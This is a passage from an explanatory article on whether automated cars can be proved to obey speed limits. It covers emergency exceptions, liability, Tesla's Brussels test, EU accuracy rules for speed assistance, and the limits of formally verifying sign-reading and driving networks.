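If the car holds 50, the lorry gains 2.8 metres every second and hits it after 3.6 seconds. If the car accelerates at 2 m/s² to 60, it loses less than 2 metres of its lead and reaches the second lane with about 8 metres to spare. It doesn't need to go that fast, however. At 56 km/h, it gets there about 2 metres ahead of the lorry. (These figures ignore the time the lane change itself takes.)

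When avoiding collisions ranks first and obeying the speed limit second, the planner rejects the plan that stays at 50 km/h because it leads to a crash. The other two plans avoid the crash, so the planner compares their largest excess over the limit, 6 km/h against 10, and picks the one that reaches 56. An engineer might reasonably find a 2-metre gap too small, and could change the top rule to require 5 metres. The planner would then choose a slightly higher speed.

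The statement "the car never exceeds 50" is now false, and no proof can rescue it. But engineers can still prove something useful if they give the exception a ceiling and an end. Let *E* mean that the software reports an imminent collision that no plan within the limit avoids. With speeds in km/h, the new specification is

G (*v* ≤ *L* + 10) ∧ G (¬ O[0,1.5] *E* ⇒ *v* ≤ *L*)

The left half sets an absolute maximum speed of 60 in a 50 zone. The right half requires the car to stay within the limit unless the software has reported an emergency in the last 1.5 seconds.

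The guard needs a small change to enforce this. While *E* is true, it clamps the acceleration using *L* + 10 instead of *L*. Once *E* ends, the ordinary clamp would be useless at first, because it would require a car doing 56 km/h to brake at 16.7 m/s² to reach 50 within one cycle. The guard instead brakes at 2 m/s² until the car is back at the limit, then returns to the ordinary clamp. From the ceiling, this takes 1.39 seconds. Adding one cycle of 0.1 seconds for the guard to detect that *E* has ended gives 1.49 seconds, just within the 1.5 that the formula allows. The proof is again an induction over control cycles, and it assumes that the limit stays the same and that the car can brake at 2 m/s².

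Whoever sets the ceiling has to choose it knowing that it may keep the car from escaping a collision. If the lorry were doing 80, the car could reach only 60 and might still be hit, though less hard than if it had stayed at 50.

The proof also doesn't establish that an emergency is real. Software has to recognise the lorry, estimate its speed and conclude that it won't stop, and parts of that software are probably neural networks. If they wrongly detected emergencies all day, the car could drive at 60 throughout without violating the formula. It still couldn't exceed the ceiling, which is the main reason to have one. Only driving data can show how often the software invokes the exception. The guard can log each use, so people could review every one.

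Different answers to the legal question thus lead to different theorems. For a 50 km/h zone, assuming that the software has the right limit, they are:

| What the law permits | What engineers can prove |
|---|---|
| No exceptions | the car never exceeds 50 |
| An offset of 10% | the car never exceeds 55 |
| A maximum set by the driver | the car never exceeds the driver's number |
| Matching other traffic | the car never exceeds the speed it has measured for nearby cars |
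| Emergencies only, with a ceiling | the car never exceeds 60, and exceeds 50 only during or just after a reported emergency |

Letting the car match traffic gives the weakest result. The bound on its speed depends on how fast other drivers go and how accurately the cameras measure their speed, so nobody can calculate the bound in advance.

### Who answers for a violation

A driver using an assistance system remains responsible for the car, as RDW repeated when it approved Tesla's system. Denmark's road authority told Reuters that drivers are fully responsible for obeying speed limits while using it. Estonia considered speeding a concern but approved the system because the driver has the final responsibility, TimesLIVE reports. The EU's rules for speed-assistance systems, published on EUR-Lex, also make the driver responsible, because signs can be missing, damaged or ambiguous.

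A driver who chooses an offset of 10% and is fined for doing 55 in a 50 zone has little reason to complain. But the driver is also responsible if the network speeds by mistake, and cannot inspect the network beforehand. Supervision gets harder as the software does more. According to GlobalAutoRegs, before a UN vote in June 2026 on extending Regulation 171, Norway warned that hands-off driving and manoeuvres started by the system could bring driver assistance too close to automated driving.

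Nobody on board a robotaxi chooses its speed, so OICA's argument for the driver's choice no longer applies. Nor can anyone press the pedal when the software registers a limit that is too low. California's rules for driverless cars make the manufacturer answerable. When such a car commits a moving violation, the police notify the manufacturer, and the state agency that issued the manufacturer's permit can restrict or suspend it. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 similarly makes a company responsible for how an authorised car drives itself, and protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for it.

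If a company deliberately allows a margin, so that its guard provably holds the car to 55 in a 50 zone, the specification is written evidence that the company meant to allow the violation. The company can't then blame inattention, as a driver caught at 55 can by saying they weren't watching the speedometer.

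## Whether the car knows which limit applies

All the proofs so far establish at most that *v* ≤ *L*, where *L* is the system-determined limit, and nothing in them connects *L* to the law. If *L*_app is the applicable limit, all that follows is

*v* − *L*_app ≤ *L* − *L*_app

The car can therefore exceed the legal limit by as much as its software overestimates that limit. If the software underestimates the limit, the car stays within the law but drives more slowly than it needs to.

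### Where the number comes from

Cars get the limit from signs, maps and general rules of law. A network reads signs by finding them in the camera image and sorting each into one of a fixed list of types. It can miss or misread a sign, or correctly read one that doesn't apply, such as a 60 for the exit lane, a limit for lorries only or one with a plate restricting it to certain hours.

The software also has to remember each speed limit until it ends. In Belgium, an ordinary speed sign applies as far as the next junction, while a sign that opens a 30 zone applies until another sign closes the zone. Software that mistakes a zone sign for an ordinary one will drop the 30 limit too early.

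A map can give the speed limit where no sign is in view, but it goes out of date and seldom includes roadworks. Satellite positioning can also place the car on the wrong road where a service road runs beside a motorway.

Many speed limits don't appear on a numbered sign. In Germany, a sign with a town's name sets a limit of 50 km/h. According to the Brussels-Capital Region's *Brussels, City 30*, the general limit in Brussels is 30 km/h, with 50 or 70 on certain major roads and 20 in residential zones. To apply such rules, the software needs the region, the type of road and sometimes the type of vehicle.

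A test in Brussels suggests that the rule for settling disagreements between these sources can also fail, even when the camera has read the sign correctly.

### Forty-one hours in Brussels

Johanna.be, a Belgian group that campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists, tested Tesla's supervised system over about 400 km from 20 to 22 July 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Tesla's self-driving mode showed many issue during tests in Brussels*. Auto.cz's *Letní test FSD v Belgii ukázal problémy s dodržováním rychlostního limitu* reports that one new Model 3 made 59 passes through 29 stretches of road with a 30 km/h limit, and that both of Tesla's settings for exceeding the limit were off.

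The car exceeded 30 km/h on 16 of the 29 stretches, or 55%. Its highest speeds on those stretches averaged 44 km/h, according to Auto.cz. Most reports give 44 km/h as the car's average speed, which must have been lower. Where the zone was clearly marked and traffic was light, the car sped on 59% of stretches, with an average peak of almost 46 km/h.

The car did somewhat better in residential zones, where it exceeded the 20 km/h limit in 5 of 12. Its screen did not show the correct limit, 30 km/h, on any of the six cycle streets.

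On many of the 30 km/h stretches, the Tesla's screen briefly showed a 30 sign as recognised, then changed the limit to 50 a few seconds later with no new sign in between, according to Autoblog.nl's *Tesla FSD rijdt continu te hard in België*. The wrong limit appeared on about 90% of the stretches. A Citroën C3 with ordinary sign recognition drove the same routes and showed the correct 30 every time, so the signs were legible.

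This makes the network that reads signs unlikely to be the cause in those cases. The map's limit may have been 50 and taken priority over the camera's reading, or the software may have treated the zone as ending at the first junction. Either would be a fault in choosing or remembering the limit. If the planner used the 50 on the screen, a car doing 44 was within its system-determined limit, and even a clamp proved correct would have allowed that speed.

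But the planner may not have used that number. The display was wrong on about 26 stretches and the car sped on 16, so on at least 10 stretches the car stayed at or below 30 although the display was wrong. Traffic or narrow streets could explain that. In an Australian case from March 2026, described in *First-hand Reports*, a Tesla held about 60 km/h on a motorway although its display correctly showed 80. A network that chooses its speed mainly from the look of the road could produce both patterns. Only the car's internal records could show which explanation is right.

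The test was also small, and a campaign group chose the 29 stretches. Even if they had been a random sample of Brussels streets with a 30 limit, the true share with speeding could be anywhere from about 36% to 74%. The results are little guide to country roads or motorways, and they cover one car and one software version, in dry weather. Claims Journal reports that Tesla didn't respond to requests for comment, and that the Dutch vehicle authority told Reuters that conclusions would need a thorough evaluation.

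Even so, a fault on half the tested streets is too common to be bad luck. By early June, Tesla had completed the 5,000 km of road tests that Belgium required (Alvarez, 2026, *Tesla completes Belgium's 5,000-km FSD Supervised local road tests*). Either those tests missed the fault, or it didn't prevent approval, or a later version introduced it.

### Limits that depend on the time of day

School zones are harder because the right limit can change while the sign stays the same. UQ News (2026) describes a 100-day test of Tesla's system in Australia in which the drivers had to intervene more than 90% of the time at time-restricted limits such as school zones. Once, the car slowed for a school zone in the evening, long after school hours. To apply the right limit, the software has to read the hours on the sign as well as the number, and determine whether it is a school day.

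The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, is considering a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless robotaxis exceed the posted limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), a one-page record opened on 9 October, covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles, both Model Ys and Cybercabs. It lists four reports, three of them from social media and included in the petition, and no crashes or injuries.

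That is thin evidence, and the agency has not yet decided whether to investigate. It must decide within 120 days of receiving the petition, by about 21 January 2027, according to Infobae's *Estados Unidos investiga si los robotaxis de Tesla superan el límite* (2026). A formal investigation could lead to a recall.

The record doesn't address whether the software failed to register the school zones or registered them and sped anyway. NHTSA made that distinction in an earlier investigation of Tesla's driver assistance, when its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) announced an assessment of whether the system can "accurately detect and appropriately respond to" signals, signs and lane markings. A clamp can correct a bad response only if the software has detected the limit.

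### The accuracy that EU law demands

New cars in the EU must have intelligent speed assistance, which warns drivers who exceed the limit or slows the car. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets the rules for it. The "perceived speed limit", which the system determines, must match the "applicable speed limit" for at least 90% of the distance in a road test, and for at least 80% of the distance on each of three kinds of road: urban, rural, and motorways or similar.

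The test route is normally 400 km long, so the system can be wrong for 40 km and still pass. Each kind of road makes up at least a quarter of the route, and at least 15% of the distance is in darkness. The manufacturer, the testers and the approval authority agree on the route beforehand. Showing a limit that is too high counts the same as showing one that is too low, although only the first error can make a car speed.

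A system with the faults seen in Brussels might pass. Suppose it is wrong on 90% of the distance in 30 zones and right everywhere else. If 30 zones make up a share *s* of the urban distance, its urban score is 1 − 0.9*s*, which is above 80% if *s* is below 22%. It would probably fail in Brussels but could pass on a route through towns where most streets have a limit of 50.

A separate test uses at least three different numbered signs that the car's map doesn't contain. The car must show the right limit no later than two seconds after passing each one. That is soon enough to warn a driver, but too late for a guard that must keep the car within the limit. If the limit drops from 50 to 30 km/h, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers 28 metres in those two seconds and another 31 metres while slowing at 2 m/s², so it would be speeding for the first 59 metres of the new limit.

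Both tests exclude damaged or covered signs, blinding sunlight, fog, heavy rain and snow. The system also doesn't have to account for the time of day and is allowed to assume the most common condition. On a street with a limit of 30 during school hours and 50 otherwise, it can show 50 during school hours. If limits vary between regions, it is allowed to use the country's more common one, so a system could assume 50 on unsigned streets in Brussels.

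These rules suit speed assistance, which the European Commission calls a "best-effort" system, because a wrong limit usually causes only a wrong warning. A robotaxi would set its speed by the wrong limit. The Citroën's perfect score in Brussels suggests that ordinary cars can do much better than 90% on well-marked streets, though a few dozen stretches of road are too few to show how much better.

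### What can be proved about a sign reader

Since so much depends on reading signs, an obvious step is to verify the network that does it. Researchers can prove that small changes to a given image don't change the network's answer, a property called local robustness. Suppose a network correctly classifies an image *x*⁰ as a 30 sign. The network gives each type of sign a score and picks the highest, so the statement to prove is

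for all *x* with |*x*_i − *x*⁰_i| ≤ ε for every *i*: *s*_30(*x*) > *s*_k(*x*) for every other sign *k*

Here *x*_i is one brightness value in the image, *s*_k is the score for sign type *k*, and ε is the largest change allowed to any value. A small colour image of 30 by 30 pixels has 2,700 such values, usually on a scale from 0 to 255. Even with ε = 1, the number of images to cover has almost 1,300 digits, which is too many to test one by one.

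For a classifier with no hidden layers, the proof is a short calculation. The lead of "30" over "50" is a weighted sum of the pixels' brightness values. Changing each value by at most ε can reduce this lead by at most ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. If the lead is 81 and that sum is 27, "30" stays ahead for every ε below 3. Deeper networks need the bounding and splitting methods that verifiers use for speed commands.

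Andreea Postovan and Mădălina Eraşcu prepared 45 problems of this kind for the 2023 verification competition, using networks trained on 43 types of German traffic sign. The networks had between 0.9 and 1.7 million parameters, and their weights were restricted to two values to keep them compact. Four of the seven tools solved between 6 and 36 problems each, with a limit of eight minutes per problem. Some tools returned wrong answers or failed to supply a counterexample. Verifiers have become faster since, but solving all 45 problems would still cover only images close to the 45 chosen ones.

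A new photograph of a sign is rarely in any of those neighbourhoods. Moving the camera slightly shifts the edges of the digits, so some pixels change from white to black. A leaf or a patch of glare affects only part of the image, but it changes the pixels there by far more than ε.

In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee stuck a short piece of black tape on an American 35 mph sign, lengthening the middle bar of the 3. The camera system in two 2016 Teslas read the sign as 85, and the cruise control began to accelerate towards that speed. A newer camera from the same supplier didn't make the mistake in limited tests. A robustness proof that covers only small changes to each pixel (a small ε) would not have ruled out this misreading, because the tape turned white pixels black.

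A network can also be robust but wrong. If it classifies a particular 30 sign as an 80, a verifier may well prove that it gives the same wrong answer for every nearby image.

### Why nobody can define a picture of a 30 sign

A proof of correctness would need a specification such as "whenever the image shows a 30 sign that applies to the car, the output is 30". A verifier can check this only if someone translates "shows a 30 sign" into a condition on pixels.

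A formula for when a 30 limit applies is hard to write. "A red ring around a black 30 on a white background" can fail at dusk, when the red may look brown, or when snow covers half of the 3. The same pattern also appears where it doesn't set the road's limit, such as on the back of some lorries, on a poster or on a sign lying in a builder's van. Each exception would need its own formula, with thresholds that fail on some other image. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, call the correctness of perception networks "hard if not impossible to specify".

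The specification could describe the scene instead of the pixels, covering every image that a camera would record with a 30 sign standing 40 metres ahead. But the verifier would then need an exact model of how light, weather, dirt and the lens turn a scene into pixels. Hsieh and colleagues consider it senseless to attempt a mathematical proof about this step, because how it depends on the surroundings is partly unknown.

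One could define an image as showing a 30 sign if most people say it does. That definition is reasonable for measuring a network's error rate, but it isn't a formula, so a verifier can't check a network against it. Even a network that always agreed with people about the number could be wrong about whether the sign applies to the car.

### Taking the lowest plausible limit

If proof can't establish that any one source is right, the guard can use the lowest limit that any source suggests:

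*L* = min(*L*_sign, *L*_map, *L*_rule)

The proof then needs a much weaker assumption: *L* is at most *L*_app as long as at least one of the three is not too high. In Brussels, a guard that kept using the 30 its camera had read would have ignored the 50, wherever the 50 came from.

Suppose the sign reader gives too high a limit at one in 200 changes of speed limit, and the map at one in 100. If the errors are independent, both are too high at one change in 20,000. But the errors often aren't independent. At new roadworks the map is always out of date, so the chance that both are too high there is the sign reader's one in 200.

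The method can also make the car drive far too slowly. If the car reads the 60 km/h sign for a motorway exit while driving at 120 km/h, the guard will brake at 2 m/s² for more than eight seconds in front of traffic that has no reason to slow down. In the Australian motorway incident, other drivers grew impatient and overtook a car that was only 20 km/h below the limit.

The guard needs a rule for discarding a limit that no longer applies or never did. Otherwise, a missed "end of zone" sign would hold the car at 30 indefinitely. But a rule that discards a 30 limit too early is one of the likely explanations for what happened in Brussels. The safety of taking the lowest remaining limit therefore depends on this rule.

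### Limits published as data

The problem would be much easier if road authorities published every limit in a form that cars could read. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the British government require traffic authorities to supply details of their traffic orders as data. If the law also made the published entry the legal limit, checking that *L* ≤ *L*_app would mean comparing two numbers.

Part of the guarantee could be proved if authorities published every reduction at least 24 hours before it took effect and the car never used a copy of the published limits more than 24 hours old. Any reduction in force would then have been public when the copy was made, so the copy would contain it. The European Commission requires map updates for speed assistance only once a year, so a car could have the wrong limit for almost a year if the limit changes just after an update.

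Time-dependent limits would also be easier to handle, because the entry could include the school's hours and holidays. The car would still need a camera for a limit that applies only "when children are present."

The 24-hour assumption fails when a water main bursts and a crew puts out a 30 sign within the hour. Current rules for speed assistance give numbered road signs precedence over any other information. A car that relied on the data alone would miss the signs that matter most in an emergency. The car also has to know which road it is on. If positioning can be wrong by 5 metres and a 50 km/h service road runs 4 metres from an 80 km/h main road, the guard should treat both limits as possible and use 50 km/h.

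### Assuming an error bound and checking it on the road

Engineers can also write a proof that allows for perception errors up to a stated size. Hsieh and colleagues tried this for a car that keeps its lane using a neural network that reads camera images. They replaced the network with a simple description that gives, for each true position of the car, a set of estimates the network might return. They made each set as large as they could while still keeping the car safe whichever estimate the controller received, and checked this safety with a program analysis tool.

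The proof guarantees nothing when the real network's estimate falls outside these sets. The researchers ran the network on simulated images to test whether its estimates fall inside them, but didn't try to prove it. In some conditions over 90% of the estimates did, and in others far fewer.

The method suits lane keeping because an error of a few centimetres does little harm. A misread speed limit is off by a whole step, such as 50 instead of 30, so a bound on the size of the error helps less than a bound on its duration. If the guard receives 80 instead of 50 for one 0.1-second cycle, a car accelerating at 2 m/s² gains only 0.7 km/h before the guard corrects it. But the error can last longer, as it did in Brussels, where the wrong limit stayed on the screen.

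For a drop from 50 to 30, the proof could assume that *L* is at most 30 from 33 metres before the sign until the lower limit ends. If the brakes are also reliable and the speedometer is correct, it follows that the car obeys the applicable limit. Engineers can check the assumption about *L* on real roads.

Checking whether the car has the right limit is harder while it is driving. The software can raise an alarm when its sources give different limits, and it would have done so wherever the Tesla read 30 and then used 50. But if a lorry hides the new sign and the map still has the old limit, the sources give the same wrong limit and no alarm sounds.

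### What evidence would settle it

For the Brussels test, a few seconds of Tesla's internal data from each stretch would probably be enough. The records would need to show the limit read from the sign, the limit passed to the planner, if any, and the car's speed. For a car doing 44 in a 30 zone, they would distinguish three faults:

| Sign reading | Limit given to the planner | Where the fault lies | Would a clamp using the planner's limit have helped? |
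|---|---|---|---|
| none, or 50 | 50 | sign recognition | no |
| 30 | 50 | choosing or remembering the limit | no |
| 30 | 30 | planning or control | yes |

If the planner receives no limit at all, as in some end-to-end networks, the fault lies in the design.

To measure how often cars identify the correct speed limit, an independent body would have to survey the legal limits on a large sample of roads, including roadworks, school zones and unsigned streets, and compare them with the limits the cars identified there. It should report overestimates separately for each kind of zone and each software version. Large fleets could pass enough signs quickly, but compiling an accurate enough record of the legal limits would take longer.

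## Whether proofs reach the networks that drive real cars

Even if a car always uses the right limit, a proof may not cover it. Its network may be too large to verify, or may take in camera images, and nobody can specify which images are possible. The car may also behave differently from the model in the proof. A clamp avoids the problems with the network, but its proof still needs a model of the car.

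### How the cases multiply

Katz and colleagues, who built Reluplex, also proved that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. This means a counterexample is quick to check once found, and any other problem with quick-to-check answers can be rewritten as a question about a ReLU network. No known method solves all such problems without the time growing explosively in the worst case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

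A logic puzzle shows how the rewriting works. The puzzle has statements *A*, *B*, *C* and so on, each true or false, and a list of conditions such as "*A* or not *B* or *C*". The question is whether some choice of true and false meets every condition. Ladner and colleagues include 100 puzzles of this kind in their competition, rewritten as networks. In a simple version, each statement becomes an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true. One neuron then checks the condition above by computing

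ReLU(*B* − *A* − *C*)

which is 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. Two more neurons per statement compute ReLU(*A*) − ReLU(2*A* − 1), which is 0 only if *A* is exactly 0 or exactly 1. Suppose the network adds up all these terms and commands

*u* = 50 − (the sum)

The network can then command 50 km/h only if the puzzle has a solution. To prove that the commanded speed always stays below 50 km/h, a verifier has to prove that the puzzle has no solution.

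Splitting into cases leads to the same exponential growth. Every undecided ReLU can double the number of cases, so 10 can produce about a thousand cases and 30 about a billion. In the worst case, a computer that is a thousand times faster can handle only ten more undecided neurons in the same time. Prebet and colleagues shrank their second highway network to two layers of 16 neurons because the computation needed to analyse it grows exponentially with its size.

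Verifiers usually do much better than the worst case. The ACAS Xu networks for aircraft have 300 neurons each, so the number of conceivable cases has 91 digits. The first checks of these networks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems with less than two minutes allowed for each, and four tools solved all 100 logic puzzles.

The difficulty of a proof depends more on the number of undecided ReLUs than on the total number. One set of competition problems includes networks that researchers rewrote to have more undecided ReLUs without changing the networks' behavior, which makes the same property harder to prove.

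### The largest networks in the 2026 competition

The competition has grown quickly. The 2025 edition had 8 teams and 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 edition had 13 tools and 30 sets, with 3,618 problems. Time limits ranged from about 20 seconds to an hour per problem, and each tool ran on a single rented computer.

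The largest network was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, with an average of 20 minutes allowed for each. Each property requires the network to give an image the same label after certain changes to its pixels, ranging from a single pixel to the whole image.

Current driving models are much larger. NVIDIA lists Alpamayo 2 Super at 34 billion parameters, about 250 times as many as VGGNet16. The part that interprets the scene has 32 billion, and the part that produces the trajectory has 2 billion. The model takes input from up to seven cameras. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo2 Super* (2026) lists its release date as 4 August 2026, and NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026) describes its model family as meant for robotaxis and other Level 4 vehicles.

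The network in the car would be smaller. Alpamayo 2 Super is a teacher model, which developers can use to train compact models for the car's computer. But a model a hundred times smaller would still have 340 million parameters, two and a half times as many as VGGNet16.

Alpamayo 2 Super is also a transformer, the design behind most language models, and transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. The competition's set of problems for transformers that process images uses two networks with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200, but Ladner and colleagues caution that this set may not expose unsound tools, because it leaves out most problems that have a counterexample. ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition.

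Alpamayo's output is also partly random, because NVIDIA's example code draws the trajectory at random from those to which the model assigns a high probability. The same camera images can therefore lead to different plans. A proof would have to cover every possible draw, for instance by treating the random numbers as extra inputs.

The size of network that can be verified is still growing. The time needed to verify the ACAS Xu networks fell from days to seconds in nine years, and verifying a network with 138 million parameters would once have seemed out of reach. For a driving network, a larger obstacle than size is stating what the verifier should prove.

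### Why camera images are harder than size alone

If a network receives only numbers, such as the car's speed and the distance to the next sign, an engineer can describe its inputs as a list of ranges. An engineer can't describe images this way. The number of possible grey images of only 80 by 64 pixels, with 256 shades, has over 12,000 digits, and nearly all of those images look like static on an old television.

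A network might command 200 km/h for some of that static. A proof that covers every possible image would then fail because of an input no camera will ever record. To exclude the static, the engineer needs a formula for realistic images, but nobody has one, just as nobody has a formula for pictures of a 30 sign.

Researchers therefore often consider only inputs very close to one recorded image. Ladner and colleagues describe 100 problems in which a network must still recognise the object in front of a camera after the camera moves slightly inside a room, for example by shifting 0.01 millimetres or turning 0.00025 degrees. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of these and found counterexamples to 6. A car at 50 km/h covers 0.01 millimetres in less than a millionth of a second. If each proof covers that distance in both directions, one metre of road would take 50,000 proofs, and they would apply only if nothing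 else in the scene changed.

### Generating the images with another network

A more promising method describes each image with a few numbers. A second network, called a generator, turns these numbers into an image, which is the input to the driving network. The verifier treats the two networks as one large network whose inputs are the few numbers, so an engineer can again describe the inputs with ranges.

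One set of problems in the 2026 competition uses a generator that draws the view from a car with another vehicle ahead. Its five inputs are the distance to that vehicle and four numbers that vary the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the estimate must be close to the distance given to the generator. α,β-CROWN proved 8 of the 21 properties and found counterexamples to 12. A similar set concerns an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. Its generator takes the aircraft's position, heading and two numbers for the surroundings. α,β-CROWN proved 59 of those 60 properties and refuted the other.

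*Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* applies the idea to a car on a simulated single-lane track. The researchers trained two networks, NvidiaNet and ResNet18, to steer from 80-by-64-pixel greyscale images. They also trained an autoencoder, whose encoder compresses each image to eight numbers and whose decoder rebuilds the image from them. For each type of steering, such as a right turn, they encoded matching images and drew a region around the resulting points in the eight-dimensional space. α,β-CROWN then checked the decoder and the steering network together over each region.

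They tested five properties. Two require the network to steer in the right direction, and three require its steering to stay within a range, such as 0.1 to 0.4. Both networks satisfied all five, and each proof took less than a second. The researchers then trained new autoencoders on images with altered brightness or added blur. NvidiaNet failed one of the range properties when the brightness varied by up to 20%. ResNet18 passed that test but failed two properties, including one about direction, when the brightness varied by up to 50%.

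The guarantee covers only images that the decoder can produce from codes inside the regions, and a real image may contain something the decoder never produces. The researchers assume that compressing and rebuilding an image barely changes the steering. They aimed for a difference of about 1% but didn't prove that this holds for all images. The regions also leave out codes far from the average, which probably represent the unusual scenes where a proof would be most useful.

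It's also unclear how well the properties capture correct steering. In one place, the paper describes labeling each image with the steering that the simulator's autopilot chose. In another, it describes sorting the images by the output of the network under test. If the second description is accurate, the proofs mainly show that a network that turns right on the sample images also turns right on similar ones, whether or not it should.

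Neither network controls speed, and the method would be harder to use for speed limits. A sign 60 centimetres wide and 40 metres away would fill less than one pixel of these images if the camera had a 90-degree view. Even with sharper images, the eight numbers would have to preserve the difference between a 30 and an 80. That difference takes up a tiny part of the picture, so an autoencoder trained to rebuild the whole scene could lose it with little increase in its training error.

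Hsieh and colleagues' lane-keeping method avoids the problem by leaving the images out of the proof, but engineers then have to test whether the perception network's errors stay within the assumed bound.

### A racing car that passed its proof

In *Case Study* (2019), Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues tested how well such proofs hold on real hardware, using a small racing car. They trained networks to steer the car through a hallway with right-angled turns. The car's laser scanner (LiDAR) measures the distance to the nearest obstacle in 1,081 directions. The throttle stayed constant, so the networks controlled only the steering, and the car's top speed was about 2.4 m/s.

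The researchers used a tool called Verisig to prove that the car would stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds, long enough to take one turn. Verisig couldn't handle all 1,081 rays, so they trained twelve networks that used only 21. It verified seven of these. A network with 41 rays was about the most it could handle. For that one, the researchers split the 20-centimetre range of starting positions into 100 slices and checked each separately. The checks took more than three hours each on average, and two hadn't finished after 24 hours. Verisig verified neither of the networks with 61 rays.

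The steering network accounted for only about a tenth of the computing time. Most of the rest was spent modeling the car and its scanner. Near a corner, a scanner ray may hit either of two walls, depending on where the car is. The tool has to follow both possibilities, and the combinations multiply as rays are added.

The researchers then drove the car ten times with each of the twelve 21-ray networks in a real hallway of the same dimensions. They did this once with most of the shiny surfaces covered and once with the hallway as it was. Adding up their results gives:

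| Networks | Safe runs, shiny surfaces covered | Safe runs, hallway unmodified |
|---|---|---|
| 7 verified | 64 of 70 (91%) | 47 of 70 (67%) |
| 5 not verified | 45 of 50 (90%) | 29 of 50 (58%) |

According to the proofs, cars driven by the verified networks should never have hit a wall. But the model of the scanner left out reflections, so the proofs didn't cover them. A ray that strikes a shiny surface can bounce away, and the scanner then reports nothing in that direction.

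In the covered hallway, the networks that Verisig failed to verify did as well as the ones it verified, although Ivanov and colleagues describe verification as strongly correlated with safe driving there. The unverified networks may have been safe too, since Verisig ran out of time in most of those cases.

The networks also varied widely around these averages. In the unmodified hallway, five of the verified networks each finished 9 of their 10 runs safely, while the other two finished 0 and 2. Verisig could verify those two only after the researchers divided the starting positions into smaller ranges, a sign that small changes in the input strongly affected their steering. The researchers therefore learned something from how hard a network was to verify, as well as from whether it was verified.

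When the researchers removed five rays near the corner in simulation, one of the two bad networks drove safely in only 24% of runs, compared with 75% for one of the good ones. They tried and failed to train a network that could cope with missing rays. Newer tools could probably handle more than 41 rays, but a faster proof based on the same model would still not have accounted for the reflections.

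### A simulator that broke the model's rules

The model can be wrong even before anyone builds a car. Prebet and colleagues had a written specification of the highway problem and a simulator that was supposed to match it. But as earlier sections described, the simulator's "brake" command could speed the car up, and its cars sometimes drove faster than the maximum speed.

The simulator also differed from the specification in less obvious ways. The specification allows the car's brakes to deliver less than full force, but the simulated brakes always delivered full force, so the network learned to rely on full braking force. The simulated cars in front also very rarely braked hard.

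Some crashes depended on how often the simulator updated the cars' positions. If a simulator moves a braking car at its old speed for a whole step before lowering the speed, the car travels too far. A car that brakes from 20 m/s at 5 m/s² needs 40 metres to stop. In such a simulator, it would need 41 metres at 10 steps a second and 40.1 metres at 100 steps a second. When Prebet and colleagues used smaller steps, the crashes that had happened despite full braking disappeared, but almost all of those caused by the network's choices remained.

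They assumed the specification was correct and attributed the disagreement to the simulator, but they note that this isn't always the right choice. When a model and a simulator disagree, either could be closer to the real car, and only measurements on the car can show which one is.

### What pushes a real car over the limit

For a speed limit, the model has to be accurate about much less than it did for the racing car. The clamp works the same way wherever the walls are. Its assumptions are that the car responds to commands as expected and that the measured speed is correct, and we can work out what happens when those assumptions fail.

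As the section on guards showed, a 5% downhill slope that the model leaves out can take the car about 0.2 km/h over the limit in one cycle. The excess doesn't grow, because at the start of each cycle the clamp measures it and commands just enough braking to cancel it, while gravity adds the same amount again.

A delayed response is worse. Suppose commands take effect 0.2 seconds late, and the network keeps asking for 2 m/s² as the car speeds up from 13.0 m/s towards a limit of 13.89 m/s. The clamp first reduces the command at 13.8 m/s, but two cycles of full acceleration have already been commanded and have yet to take effect. The car reaches 14.29 m/s, or 51.4 km/h. It then brakes too much for the same reason, speeds up again and breaks the limit about once a second.

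If the delay is known, engineers can fix this by replacing *v* in the clamp's formula, (*L* − *v*)/*T*, with the speed the car will have once the earlier commands have taken effect. If the delay varies, they need to prove that the car obeys the limit under the longest possible delay.

Tyre wear can make the measured speed wrong, and the clamp can't correct that error. Cars usually calculate their speed from the size of the wheels and how fast they turn. A new tyre has about 8 millimetres of tread and a worn one may have 1.6, which changes the radius of a typical wheel by about 2%. If someone calibrates the speedometer with worn tyres and then fits new ones, the car does 51 km/h when the measured speed is 50.

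Rounding can set a speed cap slightly too high. NVIDIA's example code runs Alpamayo 2 Super with 16-bit numbers that keep only about eight significant binary digits. Between 16 and 32, this format can represent only multiples of 0.125. A limit of 70 km/h is 19.44 m/s, which the format rounds to 19.5 m/s, or 70.2 km/h. If a network used this format, a cap in its last layer would allow speeds up to 70.2 km/h. Rounding the limit down to 19.375 m/s solves the problem.

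Rounding inside the network is less predictable, because the result can depend on the order in which a computer adds numbers. Ladner and colleagues therefore check every counterexample with one fixed version of the software that runs the network. They acknowledge that the verdict in borderline cases may still depend on such details. A manufacturer that verifies a network on one computer and runs it on another has the same problem.

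An engineer can cover most of these errors by setting the target speed below the limit. If the clamp allows for the delay, a target of about 48.5 km/h, 3% below a limit of 50, leaves enough room for a 5% slope, a 2% speedometer error and the rounding of the limit. This would not have worked for the racing car, because a wall one metre away could appear to be five metres away, and no reasonable safety margin covers an error of that size.

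### Checking the assumptions while driving

Defenders of proof reply that a monitor such as ModelPlex can check the model's assumptions during the drive and slow the car down when they fail.

This works best when the model is already nearly right. In the highway study, the simulator differed so much from the model that a full check would have switched off Prebet and colleagues' shield in most situations. They used a weaker check instead, which tested only whether the car could still avoid a crash from its current state. The shield then stayed on, but the system no longer checked whether the other car's movements matched the model.

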